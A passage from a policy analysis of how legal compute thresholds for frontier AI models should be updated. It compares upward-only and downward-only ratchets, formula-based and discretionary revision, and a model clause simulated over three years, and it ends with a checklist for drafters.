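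A downward-only rule has the opposite effect, producing an average threshold of about 4.5 × 10^25. With the same evidence and true value, the two rules' average thresholds differ by a factor of five.

| Number of estimates | Upward-only threshold ÷ true value | Downward-only threshold ÷ true value |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| 2 | 1.5 | 0.68 |
| 3 | 1.8 | 0.56 |
| 5 | 2.2 | 0.45 |
| 10 | 2.9 | 0.34 |

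The bias grows with the number of reviews. Frequent reviews usually help keep a threshold current, but under a ratchet each one is another chance for a large error to become permanent. An official who uses judgment will produce the same bias if they can raise the threshold when the evidence seems to favour it but cannot lower it when the evidence turns, because errors that set the threshold too high will remain.

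Careless wording can make the bias worse. A drafter might write that the threshold "shall increase by the percentage increase in the estimate since last year" and stays the same when the estimate falls. In the following example, the true value is 1.0 throughout, and figures are in units of 10^26 FLOP.

| | Year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 | Year 4 | Year 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| New estimate | 1.0 | 2.0 | 0.7 | 1.5 | 0.8 |
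| Highest estimate so far | 1.0 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| Lowest estimate so far | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.7 |
| Apply each increase, ignore each decrease | 1.0 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 4.3 | 4.3 |
| Geometric average so far | 1.0 | 1.4 | 1.1 | 1.2 | 1.1 |

In year 4 the estimate more than doubles, from 0.7 to 1.5, but only because it is recovering from a low figure that did not lower the threshold. Raising the existing threshold by the same proportion takes it to 4.3, more than twice the highest estimate so far. With random errors of the size assumed above, this wording would put the threshold about 4.8 times too high on average after five estimates, and the threshold would keep climbing.

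A ratchet is less biased when the true value changes quickly. If the true value grows 4.5-fold a year, as it might for a threshold tied to the largest runs, last year's overestimate rarely exceeds this year's estimate, and an upward ratchet is only about 3% too high on average. If the true value changes more slowly, halving every 18 months, a downward ratchet ends up roughly a quarter too low after five yearly estimates. The bias is worst when the true value has stopped moving, and the largest known training runs have barely grown since early 2025.

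Averaging several estimates reduces the upward bias of a threshold that can only rise, because it makes the error in each yearly figure smaller. If each figure is the geometric average of four independent estimates, the typical error falls from a factor of 2 to about 1.4. After five such figures, the threshold is about 1.5 times the correct level instead of 2.2 times. But research teams that use the same benchmarks or the same flawed statistical model are likely to make the same mistake, and averaging will not remove it. Estimates of algorithmic efficiency have these shared errors as well as ordinary noise.

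A minimum-change rule also helps. If the threshold rises only when a new estimate is at least three times the current number, a ratchet based on single estimates is about 1.7 times too high after five years. Combining this rule with averages of four estimates keeps the expected excess below 7%. The minimum must be large compared with the noise in the estimates, so the 5% trigger in the EU's platform law would do almost nothing here. But a large minimum also delays the response to a real change, which could approach threefold before the threshold moved.

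Two-way adjustment is still necessary with either remedy, because a single bad figure can get through. But it needs averaging too. Even if nothing had changed, a threshold that followed only the latest estimate would move up or down by a factor of at least 1.9 in half of all years.

### One-way rules for loans and appliances

The US Truth in Lending Act requires lenders to tell consumers what a loan will cost, but exempts many loans above a certain threshold. In 2010 Congress raised the threshold to $50,000 and provided for yearly increases in line with a consumer price index. If the index falls, the threshold stays the same.

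Regulators avoid the compounding error by tracking where the threshold would be if it had been allowed to fall, and raising the actual threshold only when this figure exceeds it. After the price index fell in 2015, the threshold stayed at $54,600 for 2016. It stayed there again for 2017 because the rise in prices over the following year had not offset the fall.

This rule protects borrowers from losing information about their loans because of a brief fall in prices. It does not support an upward-only compute threshold, because Truth in Lending covers loans below its threshold, while AI laws cover models above theirs. Forbidding decreases therefore preserves coverage of loans but prevents coverage of models from growing. A compute rule with the same protective purpose would forbid increases. The hidden figure is useful for compute thresholds too, and any drafter who writes an upward-only rule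 should copy it. It prevents the runaway growth shown in the table, though the threshold can still stay at the highest past estimate.

The ban on weakening appliance-efficiency standards is closer to a downward-only compute threshold. Under a 1987 law, the Department of Energy may tighten the standards for products such as refrigerators and air conditioners but may not loosen them. In January 2001, at the end of the Clinton administration, the department adopted a standard requiring new central air conditioners to be about 30% more efficient. Before it took effect, the Bush administration replaced it with one requiring a 20% improvement. A federal appeals court struck down the weaker standard in 2004.

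When an energy-efficiency standard can only be tightened, manufacturers who redesign their products to meet it can be confident that competitors will not win a weaker one, and energy savings do not depend on the next election. A one-way rule also suits the technology, since engineers who have learned to build an efficient air conditioner can keep building it.

Some of this reasoning applies to AI. A downward-only threshold would protect companies that had invested in safety testing from competitors lobbying for exemptions, and better training methods, like better compressors, are hard to unlearn. But the Department of Energy can measure an appliance's energy use in a laboratory, and it must find that a stricter standard is technically feasible and economically justified before adopting it. Training compute, by contrast, is only a rough proxy for danger. Experience might show that models trained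 with 3 × 10^25 FLOP are harmless, and a downward-only rule would then prevent officials from raising the threshold to exempt them.

Neither comparison is good support for the FRONTIER Act's ratchet on compute, because both one-way rules preserve protections that people already have, while the bill's rule preserves exemptions. Preserving exemptions can be a legitimate aim, but the sponsors need to defend it on its own merits.

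### Models already in use when the threshold changes

Raising the threshold can end a developer's obligations for models that people are already using. Under the FRONTIER Act, a new threshold would take effect at least 180 days after the Under Secretary published the final regulation, and would apply only to obligations arising on or after the date it took effect. Suppose the threshold rose from 10^26 to 3 × 10^26 FLOP. A developer whose only frontier model took 2 × 10^26 FLOP to train would still have to answer for an incident it failed to report before the change. If the same model caused another incident a week after the change, the developer would have no duty under the bill to report it.

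Whether that is reasonable depends on why the threshold rose. If testing had shown that models of this size posed no catastrophic risk, ending all the duties would make sense. If the official had raised the threshold for another reason, such as sparing small companies, the increase could end only the duties that apply to future models, such as publishing a report before release. Developers could still have to report incidents and protect model weights for models already in use. These duties cost less than new testing because the developer already has the staff and procedures.

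Lowering the threshold is harder to manage. A company may have trained a model without keeping the records a newly applicable law requires, and if the model is already released, the company can no longer test it before release. If the weights are available for download, the company cannot recall them or monitor every copy. It can still test the model now, publish the results and report incidents it learns about. A drafter should therefore list the duties that apply to older models instead of extending the whole law to them.

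The EU AI Act offers a precedent for a transition period. Its duties for general-purpose models began in August 2025, but it gave companies with models already on the market until August 2027 to comply. Two years is a long time in AI, and some of those models will have few users by then. The FRONTIER Act would give a newly covered large developer at least 90 days to publish its safety framework and hire an auditor. If Congress added a power to lower the threshold and kept the 180-day delay, the developer would have about nine months from publication of the final regulation to do both.

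The bill's reporting duty works fairly well for older models. Developers must publish a report when they deploy a new frontier model or substantially modify an old one, for instance by releasing its weights. If the threshold fell, a model already on the market would need no report until its developer made such a change. But a dangerous model could go without a report for as long as its developer made no such change, so a drafter might set a reporting deadline for any older model that remains in wide use.

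Advance notice of a decrease can also encourage companies to rush releases. If every model released before the effective date is exempt, companies have at least 180 days to release unfinished models and avoid the new duties. The law could instead exempt only models whose training began before the official published the proposal, with cloud-computing records as evidence of the date. That would still protect a company that had committed money to a training run in good faith, without giving anyone a reason to release a model early.

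## Choosing between formula and judgment, and combining them

After choosing what the threshold should hold constant and which way it may move, a drafter still has to decide whether a formula or an official should move it. Lawyers and economists have debated the same choice for decades, and some of their reasoning applies to compute thresholds.

### Rules, standards and promises

A speed limit of 70 miles an hour is a rule because lawmakers settle what it requires before anyone drives, whereas a duty to drive at a reasonable speed is a standard because a court decides afterwards what was reasonable. Kaplow (1992) argues in *Rules Versus Standards* that rules usually cost more to write, while standards usually cost more for people to interpret and for courts to apply. People are also more likely to do what the law wants when they can find out cheaply in advance what it requires.

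By that definition, an indexed threshold and one that an official revises are both rules, since a developer can look up either number before training a model. With a formula, the drafter does most of the demanding work at the start by choosing an index and a rate, whereas officials who revise a threshold repeat that work at every review. Kaplow's argument applies most directly to vaguer tests, such as whether a model has "high impact capabilities", which are the closest thing to a standard in AI law.

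The comparison with speed limits also fails because far fewer people depend on a compute threshold. Millions of drivers rely on a speed limit, so a little clarity saves a lot of trouble. A compute threshold matters to perhaps a few dozen developers, so a regulator can examine some of their models individually. Compute thresholds also need rewriting every year or two, unlike speed limits, which keep their meaning as engines improve.

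*From Principles to Rules* (Schuett, Anderljung and colleagues, 2024) applies this literature to AI safety requirements. It suggests starting with broad principles under close supervision and adding specific rules later, because the risks are poorly understood and regulators know less than companies do. It also suggests that whoever can update requirements most easily should write the parts that need frequent updating, which is a good reason to let an agency set the compute threshold. The paper's preference for principles applies less well to the threshold, because a company can use its own judgment about how to test a model but needs a clear answer on whether the law covers it.

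The best-known argument for binding officials to rules comes from economics. Kydland and Prescott (1977), in *Rules Rather than Discretion*, showed that the policy a government should announce can differ from the one it will later want to carry out, even if it cares only about the public's welfare. Suppose a government promises low taxes on factories so that companies will build them. Once the factories are built, the government can raise money by taxing them more, without discouraging their construction. Companies expect this and build fewer factories. The committee that awarded them the Nobel Prize (2004) called this a time-consistency problem and treated it as the paper's key insight.

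In 1977, Kydland and Prescott argued that a rule lets officials make a believable promise about future policy. *Rules versus discretion in monetary policy* explains that the case for rules had looked weak until then, because officials with discretion could always adopt whatever policy a good rule would have prescribed.

Officials who set compute thresholds face similar temptations. An official might assure a startup that the threshold will stay at 10^26 FLOP, then lower it after the startup has paid for a training run of 5 × 10^25 FLOP. Or the official might promise strict testing above 10^26 FLOP, then raise the threshold when a politically favoured company is about to fail the tests. Setting the threshold by formula makes both promises easier to believe.

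A binding formula would let companies predict the threshold, but the threshold could still be wrong, because nobody knows the right rate to build into the formula. Published estimates of algorithmic progress range from less than twofold to about sixtyfold a year. Developers also need a much shorter commitment than the builder of a factory does, because a training run lasts months. The law can protect a run by applying the threshold in force when it began, which leaves the official free to change the threshold for later runs.

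### How they compare in practice

A formula with a fixed rate is the most predictable option. If the threshold halves every 18 months, a company can calculate today what it will be in 2029. A formula that follows the largest training run lacks this advantage, because outsiders would have to forecast a figure that developers keep secret. Companies may find it easier to plan around an official who revises the threshold on a published date and within published limits than around a formula of this second kind.

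Formulas are also faster than discretionary revision, at least in the United States. According to *Legal Considerations for Defining "Frontier Model"*, an article from the Institute for Law & AI, a think tank, an agency that wants to amend a regulation must normally publish a proposal, take comments, answer them, publish the final version and wait another 30 to 60 days. Reaching the final rule takes several months to several years, and White House review of a significant rule typically adds several months. An agency can skip steps for "good cause", as the Bureau of Industry and Security did in October 2023 when it waived the 30-day wait for a rule on chip sales to China. Congress can also let an agency put a number into force first and take comments afterwards, which *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* suggests for compute thresholds. But a formula responds quickly only to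 the trend it measures. If a new training method arrives that the index does not capture, somebody has to amend the formula.

A formula shifts lobbying to the drafting stage, where the stakes are higher because a favourable rate or base date lasts for years. Once a formula with a fixed rate is adopted, companies have little left to lobby for except repeal. Under discretionary revision, officials face the same pressure at every review, and a handful of developers hold most of the evidence. A large company can time its training runs and disclosures to influence the next threshold.

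Judgment is clearly better than a formula at responding to new evidence. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* points out that even a perfect measure of effective compute would not account for protections that make a given capability less dangerous.

The harm from a badly set threshold depends mostly on what happens to a company that crosses it. If crossing means only a notification and some tests, as Heim and Koessler would prefer, a threshold three times too low is a nuisance, so a rough formula that errs low is tolerable. If crossing means a licence or a ban, the same error could close a company, so someone should look at the evidence first. The error from a formula with the wrong rate grows steadily, but anyone can compare the formula's results with new research and complain. An official's mistake may not grow, but it can be harder to spot, especially if the official published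 no reasons.

### The case for scheduled reviews

In comments on California's draft AI policy report, Arnold and Bernardo (2025), in *Draft Report of the Joint California Policy Working Group on AI Frontier Models*, call updating perhaps the most important element of an AI policy. Both work at the Institute for Law & AI. They expect a law without it to stop covering the right models by default, and they warn that lawmakers tend to leave it out unless somebody champions it. (Their example is mistaken. They describe the final SB 1047 as having no update except for inflation, but the bill let an agency change its compute thresholds every year.)

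They identify three obstacles. Companies fear sudden changes, legislators fear that an agency will extend the law too far, and agencies may lack the staff or knowledge to choose a good number. To reassure companies, they propose a fixed review schedule with set procedures. To address the lack of staff and knowledge, they would name a competent agency and give it money, data, outside experts and the capacity to act between reviews when something urgent happens.

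To prevent overreach, they propose a purpose clause that limits what the updater may change. One of their examples would confine updates to models that are the most advanced so far in some field, or that substantially increase a named risk. Another would direct the regulator to drop models it confidently believes pose little risk to public health and safety.

Some evidence suggests that scheduling reviews works. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* cites a survey for the Administrative Conference of the United States, which studies how federal agencies operate. Every agency surveyed reported that periodic reviews had led to real improvements at least some of the time, and more often where the underlying science or technology was changing. Agencies were also more likely to carry out reviews when they had a clear interval, such as "at least every X years". However, the agencies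 were judging their own work, and the survey covered regulation in general.

The proposal's main weakness is that an agency can fulfill its duty to review on time and still leave an outdated number in place. Nothing in the proposal supplies a new number if that happens. The limits on overreach could also do harm in the case that matters most. Arnold and Bernardo's example of what legislators fear is an update that multiplies the number of regulated models by several orders of magnitude. But a regulator might need to do something close to that if a new method let thousands of developers train dangerous models cheaply. A drafter should therefore define the limit by the type and severity of harm, not by the number of models.

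### The case for a capability-based definition

The Center for Data Innovation, a think tank, published a more ambitious proposal in August 2026. In *AI's Frontier Is Moving. Its Legal Definition Should Too*, Maldonado argues that the 10^26 threshold has no strong technical basis, and that it covers harmless models while missing capable ones made by distillation or by pruning, which removes parts of a trained model. New York's law originally covered distilled models, but the March 2026 amendments removed them.

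Maldonado wants Congress to direct the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the federal office that tests advanced models, to write a "dynamic" definition in consultation with industry. The definition would be based on capabilities relevant to risks such as mass casualties, and CAISI would update it regularly. A single federal definition would also keep state laws from diverging.

A capability test targets the danger directly, without guessing how much compute the danger takes. But a developer could not know whether the law applied until the model existed, so the test cannot by itself trigger duties that should begin earlier, such as protecting the model from theft during training. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* adds that there is no standard method of testing. Two competent teams can reach different conclusions, a developer can train a model to do badly on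 a known test, and it is much easier to show that a model has a dangerous ability than to show that it lacks one.

Maldonado also wants the definition to capture dangerous capabilities while staying focused on a relatively small number of models. If dangerous capabilities spread to many models, CAISI would have to give up one of these aims.

CAISI could write a good definition and then be unable to update it. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need*, published in mid-2026, credits CAISI with some of the best technical staff in Washington but describes it as sidelined. It had about $15 million for the year, roughly a sixth of its British counterpart's budget, and no statute setting out its responsibilities. In April the White House removed CAISI's new director after four days, and in June the administration stopped it from publishing its assessments of models. Congress could fix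 some of this by giving CAISI a legal mandate, more money and a duty to publish. A consensus process with industry would also cause delay, since Schuett and colleagues warn that standards with many participants can be slow to change.

Arnold and Bernardo would instead keep compute as the first filter and add capability tests after it, so the compute threshold would still need updating.

### Four ways to combine them

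Formulas and officials fail in different circumstances, so a drafter can use one to compensate for the other's failures. There are four main designs, and a law can include more than one.

When officials may override a formula, the threshold changes every year as the formula dictates unless an official publishes reasons for a different number. This keeps the threshold from freezing when the government is inattentive. But companies may ask for an override every year and usually get it, which would leave the formula with little effect. The law can make each override expire after a year and require officials to publish the formula's result alongside it, so that everyone can see how far the two differ.

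Under **official revision with a formula as the fallback**, the official is supposed to decide, and the formula applies only if the deadline passes. The choice of fallback affects how companies behave. Under SB 1047, a missed deadline would have left the old number in force, so a company that liked that number would have had a reason to withhold evidence and delay the process. If a missed deadline instead lowers the threshold, companies just below it have a reason to send in their figures promptly. People who want a lower threshold then gain from delay, but they usually have less of the evidence to withhold.

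**A formula within a cap and floor.** Limits on how much the threshold can change each year protect companies from a bad estimate or a single enormous training run, but they also slow the response to a real change. With a limit of one doubling a year, the threshold would need four annual adjustments to follow a ninefold jump like the one Grok-3 would have caused. The drafter has to specify whether later adjustments may include the part of a change that exceeded the limit. If each year's calculation starts from the capped number, that part could be lost permanently.

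A law can combine a compute threshold with a power to designate models below it, as the EU AI Act does. This power is useful for covering distilled models and models from unusually efficient developers. Designation is quick because the agency does not have to change the threshold for everyone else. But the agency must first learn that the model exists, and a developer cannot be sure in advance that its model won't be designated. Designation also works only for exceptions. If an agency designates a dozen models a year, the threshold is too high, and a law could require a full review once designations pass a set number.

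A power to exempt harmless models above the threshold is also useful. Arnold and Bernardo suggest exempting a model that has not contributed to a particular risk after months of use, or one that has fallen out of use. The drafter would have to decide who grants the exemption, on what evidence, and whether it expires.

### Making the power hold up in court

American drafters have to spell these powers out because federal courts no longer defer to an agency's reasonable reading of an ambiguous statute. The Supreme Court ended that practice in 2024 in *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo*, and an agency's reading now prevails only if it persuades the judge. *Legal Considerations for Defining “Frontier Model”* gives the example of a dispute over electric motors. In 2010 the Department of Energy defined "small electric motor" as one with between a quarter and three horsepower. Manufacturers sued,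 arguing that anything above one horsepower was not small. A court upheld the definition in 2011 because it was reasonable, but the department would probably have a harder time defending it today.

A law that regulates "frontier models" and leaves an agency to work out the number would invite the same kind of suit. An explicit power to change the number solves that problem, but it may not let the agency use a measure other than compute. In the article's example, an agency has regulated by compute for ten years when a new kind of AI appears that is powerful and cheap to train. If the agency adds a capability test, a court could strike down the test under the major questions doctrine, which requires clear authorisation from Congress for decisions of great economic or political significance. So the drafter should separately and explicitly grant the power to change the number, the power to designate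 models and any power to replace the measure.

*The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* also recommends that lawmakers provide a way to replace the metric. That is a bigger step than changing the threshold number, and a drafter might reasonably reserve it for the legislature.

### A model clause

The following clause uses all four designs. Its purpose is to keep covering the same level of danger.

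1. The compute threshold identifies models likely to be at least as dangerous as the most capable models trained with 10^26 operations by 1 January 2027.
2. On each 1 January the Agency publishes the threshold, which equals N × 2^(−m/18). N is the base number, and m is the number of months since the base date, up to a maximum of 24. At the start N is 10^26 and the base date is 1 January 2027.
3. The Agency reviews N every year and may raise it, lower it or confirm it, with published evidence and reasons. The date on which the evidence closed becomes the new base date, and the Agency recalculates the threshold when its decision takes effect.
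4. The threshold may not be less than a quarter of its level 12 months earlier, or more than four times that level. It must stay between 10^24 and 10^27.
5. After testing a model, the Agency may apply this law to one below the threshold that fits paragraph 1, or exempt one above it that does not.
6. Except under paragraph 5, a developer's duties for a model depend on the threshold in force when its training began.

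Paragraph 2 halves the threshold every 18 months, a rate near the slow end of the published estimates. If the Agency decides nothing, the decline stops after two years, when the threshold has fallen by 60%, so that a wrong rate does not compound indefinitely. Paragraph 3 allows for slow procedure by using the formula to adjust the Agency's number for the months that passed after the evidence closed. A full law would also need accounting rules, confidential reporting from developers below the threshold, and appeals.

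### Running the clause for three years

The results below are illustrations and not forecasts. They assume that the threshold of 10^26 is exactly right on the first day, that danger depends only on capability, and that the largest training run at the start is 5 × 10^26 FLOP. The three cases are:

- **Steady growth.** The largest run grows 4.5-fold a year, and better methods cut the compute needed for a given capability threefold a year.
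- **Shrinking largest run.** The largest run halves every year, perhaps because of a chip shortage, and methods stop improving.
- **Sudden efficiency gain.** Everything happens as under steady growth, but six months in, a new method cuts the compute needed by a further factor of ten, and every developer adopts it at once.

The pure formula is paragraph 2 alone, without the 24-month limit. Under pure judgment, an official reviews the evidence available each 1 January, works out the right threshold for that day without error, and puts it into force 18 months later. The mixture is the whole clause, with the same official and the same delay, except that the Agency can test and designate individual models within a few months.

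Four hypothetical developers each start a run just after the third anniversary. The leader trains the largest model of the day, which takes 4.6 × 10^28 FLOP if runs have grown and 6.3 × 10^25 if they have shrunk. A larger startup uses 3 × 10^25 FLOP, a smaller startup 2 × 10^25 and a public laboratory 2 × 10^24. These sizes were chosen to fall between the competing thresholds, so the table exaggerates how often the rules would disagree about a real company.

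| Case | Rule | After 1 year | After 2 years | After 3 years | Covered after 3 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steady growth | Right threshold | 3.3 × 10^25 | 1.1 × 10^25 | 3.7 × 10^24 | Leader, both startups |
| | Pure formula | 6.3 × 10^25 | 4.0 × 10^25 | 2.5 × 10^25 | Leader, larger startup |
| | Pure judgment | 1.0 × 10^26 | 1.0 × 10^26 | 3.3 × 10^25 | Leader |
| | Mixture | 6.3 × 10^25 | 4.0 × 10^25 | 1.3 × 10^25 | Leader, both startups |
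| Shrinking largest run | Right threshold | 1.0 × 10^26 | 1.0 × 10^26 | 1.0 × 10^26 | Nobody |
| | Pure formula | 6.3 × 10^25 | 4.0 × 10^25 | 2.5 × 10^25 | Leader, larger startup |
| | Pure judgment | 1.0 × 10^26 | 1.0 × 10^26 | 1.0 × 10^26 | Nobody |
| | Mixture | 6.3 × 10^25 | 4.0 × 10^25 | 4.0 × 10^25 | Leader, unless exempted |
| Sudden efficiency gain | Right threshold | 3.3 × 10^24 | 1.1 × 10^24 | 3.7 × 10^23 | All four |
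| | Pure formula | 6.3 × 10^25 | 4.0 × 10^25 | 2.5 × 10^25 | Leader, larger startup |
| | Pure judgment | 1.0 × 10^26 | 1.0 × 10^26 | 3.3 × 10^24 | Leader, both startups |
| | Mixture | 6.3 × 10^25 | 4.0 × 10^25 | 9.9 × 10^24 | Leader, both startups, laboratory by designation |

If growth is steady, all three rules leave the threshold too high after three years, by a factor of about 7 for the formula, 9 for judgment and 3.6 for the mixture. The mixture does better because the official corrects the level and the formula then makes up for part of the delay.

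Pure judgment works best when the largest training run shrinks. The right threshold then covers no new models, because nobody is training one as capable as those the law was meant to cover. The formula's threshold still falls and unnecessarily covers two developers. Combining formula and judgment sets the threshold 2.5 times too low, and the leading developer has to apply for an exemption.

After the sudden gain, an official with an 18-month delay leaves the threshold at 10^26 for two years, while both startups and the laboratory can train dangerous models. The threshold then drops thirtyfold in a day. The mixture's cap prevents such a sudden drop but leaves the threshold 27 times too high after three years, so the law depends on designation to cover the laboratory. The Agency could designate it only if it had heard of a model trained with a fifth of the threshold's compute. By then, the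 right threshold has also fallen below the clause's floor of 10^24, which only the legislature can change.

Across the three cases and three dates, the largest error is a factor of 90 under pure judgment, 68 under the pure formula and 36 under the mixture. The mixture is best only by this measure.

Other assumptions would change the ranking. If the official could act in 6 months instead of 18, the threshold under pure judgment would be 3 times too high after three years of steady growth, slightly better than under the slow mixture. Speeding up the procedure helps about as much as adding a formula, and a drafter can do both. The example also assumes, unrealistically, that the official never makes a mistake or gives in to a lobbyist. And it favours this formula over one that follows the largest run. A threshold of one-fifth of the largest run would also start at 10^26, but steady growth would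 raise it to 9.1 × 10^27, where it would cover only the leader. If the largest run shrank, the threshold would fall to 1.3 × 10^25 and cover the leader and both startups, although none of their models would be dangerous by the standard in paragraph 1.

### Tests for any updating clause

Both *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* and Arnold and Bernardo list properties of a good threshold, such as being hard to evade and letting developers tell early that it applies to them. Several of the tests below adapt those properties to the clause that changes the threshold.

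1. **Purpose.** Does the clause state what the number should hold constant, and as of what date? If two officials could cite it for opposite changes, it fails.
2. **Arithmetic.** Give the clause and the same data to two people. Do they calculate the same threshold for next January?
3. **Data.** Who supplies the figures, can an outsider check them, and can one company move the result? What happens if the source stops publishing?
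4. **Notice.** Can a developer find out before training starts whether the law will apply, and rely on the answer until the run ends?
5. **Silence.** What number applies if the official does nothing for one year, and for three? Who benefits from the delay?
6. **Age of the evidence.** How old will the evidence be on the day a new number takes effect, and how far could the right answer have moved by then?
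7. **Direction.** Can the number go up and down, and can officials reverse a change that turns out to be wrong?
8. **Limits.** How many adjustments would the clause need to follow a real tenfold change? With a fourfold limit, the answer is two.
9. **Exceptions.** Can officials reach a dangerous model below the threshold and release a harmless one above it? How would they learn that the first one exists?
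10. **Evasion.** Could a company avoid the law by distilling a larger model, splitting a training run or shifting computation to the time of use?
11. **Authority.** Does the law expressly grant each power the official will need, including any power to use a measure other than compute?
12. **A trial run.** Calculate the threshold for the next three years under steady growth, a shrinking largest run and a sudden efficiency gain. Which real companies gain or lose duties in each case, and would the legislature have voted for that result?
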